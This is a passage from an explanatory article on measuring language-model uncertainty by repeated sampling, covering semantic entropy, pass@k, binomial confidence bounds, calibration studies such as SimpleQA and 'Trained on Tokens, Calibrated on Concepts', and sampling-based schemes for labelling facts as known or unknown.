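| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the other samples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
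| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

We would expect this advantage over the entropy of exact wordings if much of the variation in a model's sentences is only in phrasing. The discrete version also did well on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 fairly obscure people. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false, and the method did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

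An AUROC of 0.79 still means that the right answer looks more uncertain than the wrong one in about one pair in five. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't detect an error that a model repeats every time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

Later comparisons support the discrete version but are less favorable to the method as a whole. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the standard and discrete versions score 0.791 and 0.779 on TriviaQA with a small Falcon model, and their scores are equally close on the other question sets, so token probabilities evidently add little.

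The grouping step matters far more. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested semantic entropy on 18 combinations of models and question sets, half of them involving images, and got a mean AUROC of only 0.61. The entailment models they examined often separated answers that state the same fact at different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Hoche and colleagues then trained a small model to recognise when two answers state the same fact. When this model grouped the answers, the mean AUROC rose to 0.73, and on TriviaQA it rose from 0.58 to 0.84. Farquhar and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in their main experiments, so the low scores don't overturn their results. But a semantic entropy score is hard to interpret without knowing how the answers were grouped.

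McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, ranked ten methods by how well they flagged wrong answers from five small models. Two estimates of how many distinct meanings a model could produce ranked above semantic entropy, as did a method that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of strict groups. In the tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, the probability of a single answer reached an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 for consistency across samples. That comparison is not quite fair, because the model was right 61% of the time in one condition and 51% in the other, but it raises the question of whether repeated sampling is worth the extra computation when token probabilities are available.

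Long answers need a different approach, since a biography may be right about a birthplace and wrong about a career. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales take one response, draw 20 more to the same prompt, and check each sentence of the first against the others. A sentence is probably true if the other responses support it, and suspect if they contradict or never mention it. Using 238 passages written by GPT-3, they tested five ways of comparing the responses, from matching words to asking a language model whether a sample supports the sentence. More samples improved detection, but by diminishing amounts. The method needs neither token probabilities nor an outside database, but like semantic entropy, it can miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

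### How much a small sample can show

If each answer is correct with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct answers $c$ among $n$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(c)=\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}$$

A 95% interval contains the values of $p$ that are reasonably compatible with the count. The standard exact method rules out any $p$ that would produce a count this high or higher less than 2.5% of the time, or a count this low or lower less than 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from 36% to 83% for 11 correct answers out of 18, and from 6% to 48% for 4 out of 18. Ten times as many samples with the same proportion correct (110 out of 180) would narrow the first interval to between 54% and 68%.

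A researcher who gets no correct answers can still calculate how often the model might be right. The 95% upper bound is the $p$ at which $n$ wrong answers in a row would have a 5% chance of occurring:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Samples, none correct | 95% upper bound on $p$ |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Calderon and colleagues drew eight samples per question. Eight wrong answers are enough to show that a model does not usually recall a fact, wherever one sets the threshold for calling it known. But a model that recalls the fact a quarter of the time would still miss it in all eight samples about 10% of the time. Even a bound on the recall rate based on 1,000 samples applies only to the wording and sampling settings used.

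Small samples also tend to understate entropy because they miss rare answers. If a model gave three answers with probabilities 11/18, 4/18 and 3/18, the entropy calculated from ten samples would average 0.82, while the true entropy is 0.93. McCabe and colleagues found the same bias in real models when they compared ten samples with 100. With five samples, as in the experiments by Arana and colleagues, entropy can take only seven values, one for full agreement and six for different degrees of disagreement.

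### pass@k and lucky guesses

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. They drew $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain at least one of them:

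$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 1989 is the right year for the lighthouse. A declined answer counts as a failed attempt, so $n=20$ and $c=4$. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 samples, and 4,368 of them don't include 1989. This makes pass@5 equal to $1-4{,}368/15{,}504$, or 72%. The shortcut $1-(1-4/20)^5$ gives 67%. It would be exact if the model's true probability of answering 1989 were 20%, but 20% is only an estimate. On average the shortcut gives too low a score, a bias that Chen and colleagues warn about.

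Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the tiny model Pythia-160M reached the right answer to 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample each and 57% with 10,000. Some of the increase may well be luck, since the answers to many such problems are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues point out that a model would eventually solve every problem if it gave every possible sequence some probability.

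For facts, luck is a more serious problem. A model that has learned only that the last keeper left some time in a span of 500 years, and picks a year from that span uniformly at random, has an 86% chance of producing the right year at least once in 1,000 samples. A high pass@k at large $k$ may therefore reflect the number of plausible answers more than what the model has learned about the lighthouse. If 1989 came up 40 times in those 1,000 samples and the neighbouring years about twice each, that would be much better evidence of recall.

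Even in mathematics, a right answer can also be hard to pick out from the other samples. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems when given 10,000 samples per problem. Without an answer key, the best selection method they tried chose a right answer for only 41%.

### What else moves the score

Temperature affects all of these scores. If the lighthouse probabilities are those in the simplified example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces entropy from 0.93 to 0.57, with declined answers left out. If 1989 is right, it also reduces the true pass@5 from 67% to 43%. The best temperature depends on the score. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8. The higher temperature helps pass@100 because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success.

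A less visible setting is *nucleus sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 90%. In the simplified example, the three years together have a probability of exactly 90%, so this setting would remove the declined answers entirely. It could also remove a correct answer with a probability of 5%. The absence of that answer from a thousand samples would then not show how probable the answer was before the cutoff.

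The answer format a prompt asks for can also change how often a model is right and how easy its answers are to group. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single brief but complete sentence in their main experiments, but told GPT-4 to use as few words as possible because it otherwise gave long, heavily hedged answers.

The grader, often another language model, can also make mistakes, and pass@k magnifies some of them. If a grader accepts a random 2% of wrong answers, a model that is never right has an 87% chance of being marked correct at least once in 100 samples. In practice the errors may be less random, because a grader that accepts "1988" once will probably accept it every time. Errors in the answer key can instead lower the score. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B failed to reach 100% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems because the key contained a wrong answer.

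At a temperature of zero, the variation that Thinking Machines traced to server load comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the batch size affects the order. The lab says this happens on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips as well as graphics processors (quoted by Willison). These differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied. If 20 runs at temperature zero give 1987 nineteen times and 1989 once, the model may therefore assign the two years almost equal probability, and the 95% agreement does not estimate any probability in the model.

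If a developer fixes the temperature, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.2, an experimenter can still calculate agreement and discrete semantic entropy. But comparing these scores with those of another company's model is risky, since one model may look more certain only because of its settings.

### Many samples from one source

The binomial calculations treat samples as independent draws from the model's probability distribution, which is reasonable for separate conversations at a fixed temperature. But the samples are not independent evidence about the lighthouse, because they all come from the same parameters. If 101 people each consulted a different archive, and each had a 60% chance of finding the right year, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. With a model, if the parameters favour 1987 but the keeper left in 1989, more samples only make a wrong majority more likely.

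*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) illustrates how badly the comparison with a crowd can fail. It simulates independent votes on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as if every question were equally hard. The simulated votes settled on a wrong answer at most 0.6% of the time in three of four settings, while the observed rates were 42% to 60% across all four. Real models find some questions much harder than others, and on the hard ones their errors don't cancel out.

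Answers from separately trained models are closer to independent than repeated samples from one model, though such models still learn from much of the same text. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares a vote among different models with the same number of samples from one model, and concludes that the decisive advantage of different models is that their errors are less correlated.

Another remedy is to check the answers against something outside the model. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, asked a model repeatedly for the nutrient content of foods and, when the answers agreed closely, checked the figure rather than accepting it. They tested whether the figures were consistent with one another (the different kinds of fat in a food, for instance, should add up to its total fat) and looked up the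 values that failed. On 30 ingredients, the typical error in the nutrient ratios was 31.9% when they took the median of repeated answers and 10.1% when they used the full procedure.

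## Whether frequent answers are more often correct

Agreement among samples helps in judging unchecked answers only if it correlates with accuracy. If a model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples on each of many questions, is that answer correct for about 70% of the questions?

To find out, researchers sort questions with known answers into bins by agreement and plot the accuracy of the most common answers in each bin. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals agreement. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the plot to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin $b$ weighted by its number of questions $n_b$:

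$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Agreement can rank answers by reliability even when it is far from the probability that they are correct. Suppose a model answers 300 questions with 90% agreement and gets 60% of them right, and answers another 100 with 50% agreement and gets 40% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25, which is poor, but the answers with higher agreement are still right more often.

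### OpenAI's test of 2024

Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models every SimpleQA question 100 times at a temperature of 1, requesting a best guess and a percentage confidence each time. They grouped the answers by string match, which compares text rather than meaning, and scored only the most common answer to each question. They then sorted the questions by the frequency of that answer into 30 equal bins of about 144 questions. They also plotted accuracy against the models' stated confidence.

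Accuracy rose with answer frequency in all four models, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview. Accuracy also rose with stated confidence, but stated confidence was consistently higher than accuracy in all four models. Wei and colleagues published the curves but not their calibration errors, so the last two columns below can only describe the curves. The scores come from the main SimpleQA evaluation.

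| Model | Correct | Declined | Answer frequency | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | Best calibrated of the four | Too high, but better calibrated than o1-mini |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | Better calibrated than GPT-4o mini | Too high, but better calibrated than GPT-4o mini |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | Worse than GPT-4o | Too high |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | Worse than o1-preview | Too high |

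(For answer frequency, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) compares GPT-4o with o1-mini, where the paper compares it with GPT-4o mini. One of the two is probably a slip.)

Newer models have superseded all four, so these results don't show how far to trust agreement among a current model's answers. They do show that, on hard factual questions, an answer's frequency can come close to the probability that it is correct.

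Calibration was harder for the weaker models than the table suggests. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a model with low accuracy has to vary its answers widely to avoid overconfidence. GPT-4o mini's most common answer to a question would have had to appear in only about 9 of every 100 samples on average.

String matching may also have made o1-preview look better calibrated than it is, because it counts "1987" and "in 1987" as different answers. Grouping answers by meaning could only have raised the frequencies, which would have moved o1-preview's curve towards overconfidence. Filtering SimpleQA's questions, however, probably made agreement among GPT-4o's answers look less reliable than it is.

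### Why predicting words might calibrate meanings

Developers don't train language models to make answer frequency match accuracy, so it isn't obvious why the two should match. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for *base models*, which have learned only to predict the next token of their training text. Developers usually tune such a model further before releasing it as an assistant.

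The theory concerns classes of meaning. For a question $x$, let $\pi_x(k)$ be the total probability of all the wordings that express answer $k$, and let $k^*$ be the answer with the highest total. Agreement estimates $\pi_x(k^*)$ if the researcher groups answers by meaning. The model is *semantically calibrated* on a set of questions if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$\Pr\bigl[k^*\text{ is correct}\mid \pi_x(k^*)=c\bigr]=c$$

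During training, the model receives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a large group of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them. Its average penalty for the choice between the top answer and everything else is $-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3$, or 0.696. If it lowered the probability to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. A miscalibrated model could therefore predict its training text better with one simple correction.

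Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction that depends on its confidence alone would reduce the penalty. They then assume that training has already made any correction that the model can easily learn. This assumption has only partial theoretical support, but it is fairly modest because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor.

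A correction is easy to learn only if the model can carry it out one token at a time. To make 1987 less likely, the model must adjust its first word according to how often each possible opening leads to 1987. The required adjustment multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

and then rescales the results to add up to one. Here $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up as 1987 if that token comes next, and $\tau$ is the size of the correction, which is negative if confidence should fall. The arithmetic is simple for a model that can estimate $g$.

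Calibration should therefore emerge if the model can predict its own distribution over answers before it starts to answer, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. A model can plausibly do this for the capital of France, but probably not for a problem that takes a page of working. The questions must also resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

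### Base models, tuning and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately. Tuning by reinforcement learning or similar methods can destroy this calibration, because it rewards preferred or correct responses and no longer penalises inaccurate probabilities. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering, can also destroy it, because the model often can't predict which answer the reasoning will produce.

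The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. For each question, they showed the model five examples, drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

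The calibration errors below are for three Qwen3 models on the harder mathematics set. (Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version of the ECE.)

| Parameters | Base, one word | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

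When the tuned models answered in a single word, their errors were even larger, between 0.94 and 0.95. An error that large is possible only if nearly all of a model's samples agree and the grader marks nearly all the answers wrong. The format of the answers may be partly responsible.

In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version tuned by imitating example responses were both fairly well calibrated. Imitation tuning uses the same kind of penalty as the original training. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation, was much worse calibrated. That method trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The poor calibration therefore seems to come from the training objective rather than from tuning itself, although Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in the abstract of their later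 conference version.

Other experiments on mathematics had similar results. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes overconfident models even more overconfident. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the researchers adjusted how strongly the training encouraged or discouraged varied output. Models that retained less variety became more overconfident.

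Reasoning instead made base models underconfident on grade-school problems, because the right answer almost always won the vote but often by a small margin. If the winning answer has 60% of the samples and is right 99% of the time, the calibration error is 39 points, but this would matter little to a user who only wants the right answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about self-prediction directly. They trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to give final answers immediately, each as often as it appeared in the model's own samples. Where the add-on could learn those frequencies, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did worst on answers that followed a chain of thought. This is the most distinctive evidence for the theory because the add-on requires no answer key, but it covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one set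 of mathematics problems.

### Does o1-preview contradict the theory?

OpenAI's best-calibrated model is a reasoning model that its developers had tuned well beyond next-token prediction. This is surprising but does not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who predict only that such models have no particular reason to be calibrated. They also did not test chain-of-thought reasoning on TriviaQA or SimpleQA. On a factual question, such as one about a lighthouse, a model may well be able to predict its final answer before it starts reasoning, which it usually can't do for a hard equation.

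The two studies also make different comparisons. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning damages calibration in base models that start with almost no calibration error. All four models in OpenAI's test were already tuned, and reasoning can improve calibration in tuned models. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning cut the tuned models' calibration error from about 0.5 to between 0.10 and 0.15. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a smaller improvement on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the calibration error of its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.22 and the accuracy of its majority answers rose from 52% to 58%.

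Part of the explanation is that a more accurate model has less room for overconfidence, since an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration in overconfident models. Accuracy alone might therefore explain much of the calibration gap between o1-preview, which answered 43% of SimpleQA correctly, and o1-mini, which answered 8%. It explains the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o less convincingly, because their scores were only 4.5 percentage points apart.

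Reasoning may help with factual questions in another way, by leading the model to consider alternatives. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. On TriviaQA, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had a calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary version, though their accuracy was almost the same. But the paper measured stated confidence, which can become better calibrated without any change in how often a model repeats an answer.

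So the two findings don't conflict, but they don't explain o1-preview's result either. The overconfidence from tuning and the underconfidence from reasoning may have cancelled out, and string matching may have contributed. To settle this, someone would have to sample a tuned model's answers to factual questions with and without reasoning, and group them by meaning.

### Agreement, token probability and stated confidence

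Two cheaper alternatives to agreement need only a single answer: its token probability, if the developer discloses it, and the confidence that the model states when asked. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared these measures on Llama 3.2 3B, along with CoCoA, a method that combines an answer's token probability with its similarity to ten other samples. Their results for TriviaQA were as follows:

| Measure | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
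|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 50% | 68% | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence, five answers combined | 50% | 71% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Similarity of five answers | 51% | 38% | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Token probability | 61% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| CoCoA | 61% | 69% | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Stated confidence performed worst on both measures. It was almost useless on grade-school mathematics, where it averaged 98.8% although only 65% of the answers were right, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.55).

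The calibration errors for the other measures need more caution. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities so that the most probable answer in the test set scored 1 and the least probable scored 0. Each score therefore depends on the other answers in the set, and adding a few harder questions would change it. Their similarity score also differs from answer frequency. The AUROCs are easier to interpret because they depend only on how the answers are ranked, although the unequal accuracies still complicate the comparison.

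Other evidence doesn't clearly favor any measure. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and the model's estimate of whether its answer was true on 50 GPQA questions, and the differences were well within the margin of error. Asking for confidence after the model answers, rather than before, seems to help little on factual questions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports minimal improvement on TriviaQA, and slightly worse results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

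### Ranking answers and estimating probabilities

Whether miscalibration matters depends on the user's task. An archivist with 500 generated dates and time to check 100 needs only a ranking, and should start with the dates on which the samples agree least. A pharmacist who will accept an answer only if it has less than a 1% chance of being wrong needs a well-calibrated probability.

When Hobelsberger and colleagues kept only the TriviaQA answers with a CoCoA score above 0.8, accuracy rose from 61% to 87%, and 264 of the 500 answers remained. The score only had to rank the answers for this to work, so it didn't matter that a score of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of being right.

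A starker example comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), in which a model estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in mathematics. Its estimates for 87 of them averaged 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. The AUROC was nevertheless 0.71, so the estimates would have helped someone decide which problems to try first. (These were stated probabilities for research problems, so they say nothing directly about sampled facts.)

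Agreement depends on temperature in real models, as it does in the lighthouse example. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's agreement fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, while the accuracy of single answers stayed near 37% until the temperature passed about 1.6. Average agreement must have matched average accuracy at some temperature in that range, but only as a result of which temperature the experimenter chose.

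A researcher who has an answer key for some questions can use it to correct the figures. In the invented example with an ECE of 0.25, they would read 90% agreement as a 60% chance of being right and 50% agreement as a 40% chance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a similar correction to a model's confidence on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice, before using another 1,000 for the main experiment. A correction that preserves the order of the figures can't improve the ranking. Any correction also holds only for similar questions, the same model and the same settings, so one fitted to questions about famous lighthouses could fail badly on obscure ones.

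Developers can try to train a model to be calibrated. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards correct samples for agreeing with the other samples and incorrect samples for disagreeing with them.

### Is a more consistent model more reliable?

All of this concerns one model's answers to different questions. When two models are compared, the one whose samples agree more is not necessarily more accurate. Ding analysed 265,000 samples drawn by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 89%, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its majority answers were right slightly less often (48%, compared with 52% for mini). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPQA offers four options per question and requires reasoning,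 so these figures may not apply to open factual questions.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found a more troubling pattern in medicine. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for consistency across related prompts rather than across repeated answers to the same prompt. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In others, it produces an explanation or an example of a concept and later judges its own work. The researchers adjusted the scores for chance, so 0 meant chance-level agreement and 1 meant perfect agreement.

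They then measured how often each model reproduced mistakes from a collection of errors that physicians had confirmed. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, higher consistency was associated with more of these mistakes, even after they controlled for accuracy on a standard medical test. The coefficient was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so a model whose consistency score was 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake, which would raise a 30% rate to about 35%.

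Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes about that concept (the coefficient fell to 0.147, p = 0.66). The relationship across models is a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency, but it doesn't help users decide which of a given model's answers to distrust.

Even the comparison across models covers only ten models, and the association was substantially weaker without one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it has written would score as consistent on many of the tests, and might also overlook a missing safety warning.

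## Sorting facts into known, weakly known and unknown

A researcher with an answer key can sort facts by how often the model recalls them, rather than relying on agreement among its answers. Developers use the resulting labels to decide which questions a model should decline and which facts to keep out of its training data. The two schemes described here both depend on sampling, but they can label the same fact differently.

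### Where to draw the lines

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a four-way scheme called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using questions generated from Wikidata such as "Where was X educated?" The procedure for each question is:

1. Write a prompt that shows the model four other questions of the same kind with their answers, followed by the question itself. Make ten such prompts, each with different examples.
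2. For each prompt, take one greedy answer (temperature zero) and draw 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5. This gives 10 greedy answers and 160 samples.
3. Compare them all with the answer key and assign a category.

| Category | Greedy answers | Samples | Share of 81,700 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 25% |
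| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 34% |

When PaLM 2-S was asked for the capital of Toledo District, its greedy answers included both Belmopan and the correct answer, Punta Gorda, so that fact is MaybeKnown. Its greedy answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director and actor. The correct answer, journalist, appeared only in sampled answers, so that fact is WeaklyKnown.

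A model that had learned nothing about McGrew could still guess "journalist" now and then. This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' argument that a model which sometimes gives the correct answer must have some association with the fact. If a model guesses correctly by luck in 2% of samples, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 160 samples will be right.

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) use a simpler scheme with three labels. They draw eight samples at a temperature of 0.7 and take no greedy answers. A fact is known if at least 75% of the samples are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. With eight usable samples, a known fact has six or more correct answers, a weak one has two to five, and an unknown one has one or none. The model that guesses right 2% of the time would get two or more correct answers only about 1%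 of the time. But the scheme also misses faint knowledge, since a fact that the model recalls in a tenth of its samples would be labelled unknown about 81% of the time.

The schemes can disagree widely on the lighthouse question. Suppose the greedy answer is always 1987, regardless of the choice of example questions.

| If the true year is | Correct answers | SliCK | Three-way scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
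| 1987 | 11 of 18 (61%) | HighlyKnown | Weak |
| 1989 | 4 of 18 (22%) | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
| 1985 | 3 of 18 (17%) | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
| Some other year | 0 of 18 | Unknown | Unknown |

(Aijaz and colleagues count declined answers as incorrect, which would lower the percentages but leave the labels unchanged.)

If the keeper left in 1987, SliCK puts the fact in its highest category because 1987 is the model's most likely answer, even though it appears in little more than half of the samples. The three-way scheme uses that frequency, so its categories are sensitive to temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of 1987 in the simplified example is 81%, and the scheme would count the same fact as known.

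Both schemes also depend on the grader. Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key. Of 100 non-matching answers they examined, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer and four were more or less specific than the key. For example, the key places a town called Benedict in Hubbard County, so the less specific answer "Minnesota" would count as wrong.

### Nearly 800,000 obscure facts

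Aijaz and colleagues applied their scheme to 791,060 facts about Arab culture, taken from Arabic Wikipedia. GLM-5.2, a language model they did not test, wrote one question about each fact in Arabic and one in English. The researchers asked five open models both questions, which gave about 1.58 million labels per model. The models had between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters. The researchers chose obscure facts to make the test hard.

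For every model, most of the facts were unknown, from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, measured by page views, at least 58% were unknown for each model. Larger size helped only a little. For Google's Gemma 4, 17% of the facts in English were known with 31 billion parameters, compared with 10% with 12 billion.

The 25% threshold made little difference to these totals, because the models gave no correct answer in any of the eight samples for 91% to 98% of the facts labelled unknown. Grading errors probably mattered more. The grader checked whether each response contained the correct answer or a recognised variant of it. Another language model regraded about 1,080 responses from each of four models. After adjustment for how common each label was, this check put the grader's error rate at 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and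 13.4% for gpt-oss-120B. Most of the errors were correct answers that the grader had rejected, so the true shares of unknown facts are probably somewhat lower than reported, especially for gpt-oss-120B, and small differences between models may not be real.

The labels also vary from one set of samples to the next. Aijaz and colleagues drew eight new samples from Gemma-4-12B for 5,004 of the facts and labelled them again. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the facts first labelled unknown, 93.3% of those labelled known and only 59.6% of those labelled weakly known.

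The weak label is unstable, as one would expect from eight samples. A fact that the model recalls half the time has an 82% chance of getting the weak label in any one round. The chance falls to 63% for a fact that it recalls a quarter of the time, which would get the unknown label in most of the other rounds. A fact that the model never recalls gets the unknown label every time, unless the grader makes a mistake. A single weak label is therefore poor evidence about an individual fact, though a large group of weak facts can still differ reliably from a group of unknown ones.

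### How the high share of unknowns affects the results

When most facts are unknown, even a crude method of identifying them looks accurate. A program that labelled every fact unknown, without querying the models, would match 67% to 93% of the labels.

The study's most practical finding is that one sample is usually enough to identify an unknown fact. When a model's single answer was wrong, the label based on eight samples was "unknown" 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. This percentage is the *precision* of using one wrong answer to flag a fact as unknown. Calling every fact unknown would have given a precision of 71% to 88%, so using the single sample improved precision by 8 to 20 points.

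The same test would do much worse on easier questions. Suppose a model gets 99% of unknown facts wrong and 25% of all others, which is close to what the study's figures imply. The table applies these rates to two sets of 1,000 facts.

| | 850 facts unknown | 200 facts unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts flagged | 842 | 198 |
| Other facts flagged | 38 | 200 |
| Precision | 96% | 50% |

The model behaves identically in both columns. A developer who tried the one-sample test on famous facts might therefore find that half of the flagged facts were ones the model could often recall. The study also slightly overestimates the test's accuracy because the single sample was one of the eight that determined the label.

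One sample can't identify weakly known facts, because the share of correct answers is either 0% or 100%. Aijaz and colleagues found that separating weakly known facts from known ones takes at least four samples. They therefore suggest drawing one sample for every fact and more only for those the model gets right. They estimate this would cut the computing time for Gemma-4-12B from 39 hours to 7 on a machine with eight H100 processors. The saving is smaller, about two- to threefold, for models that reason before they answer.

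The high share of unknowns also complicates the claim in the paper's title. To measure how far two models' unknown facts coincide, Aijaz and colleagues used the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Between models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones. But large sets overlap heavily by chance. If two models each failed to recall a random 850 of 1,000 facts, about 722 facts would be unknown to both and 978 to at least one, giving an overlap of 0.74. The overlap between their sets of 150 known facts would be only 0.08.

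Aijaz and colleagues compared the overlap in facts between each pair of models with what chance would produce. The overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times chance for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times chance for known facts. Most facts unknown to one model are also unknown to another, but known facts overlap more relative to chance, perhaps because the models learned from much of the same text.

The raw overlap is still useful, because a list of one model's unknown facts identified those of a model from another family with a precision of 76% to 99%, which is 4 to 22 percentage points higher than calling every fact unknown. A developer could therefore start with another model's list and use the samples on other facts. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the overlap. To check, the researchers had a language model compare 1,500 entries with the Wikipedia sentences behind them. It found no contradictions,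 although in 12% of cases the sentence didn't fully establish the answer.

### Whether the labels predict later learning

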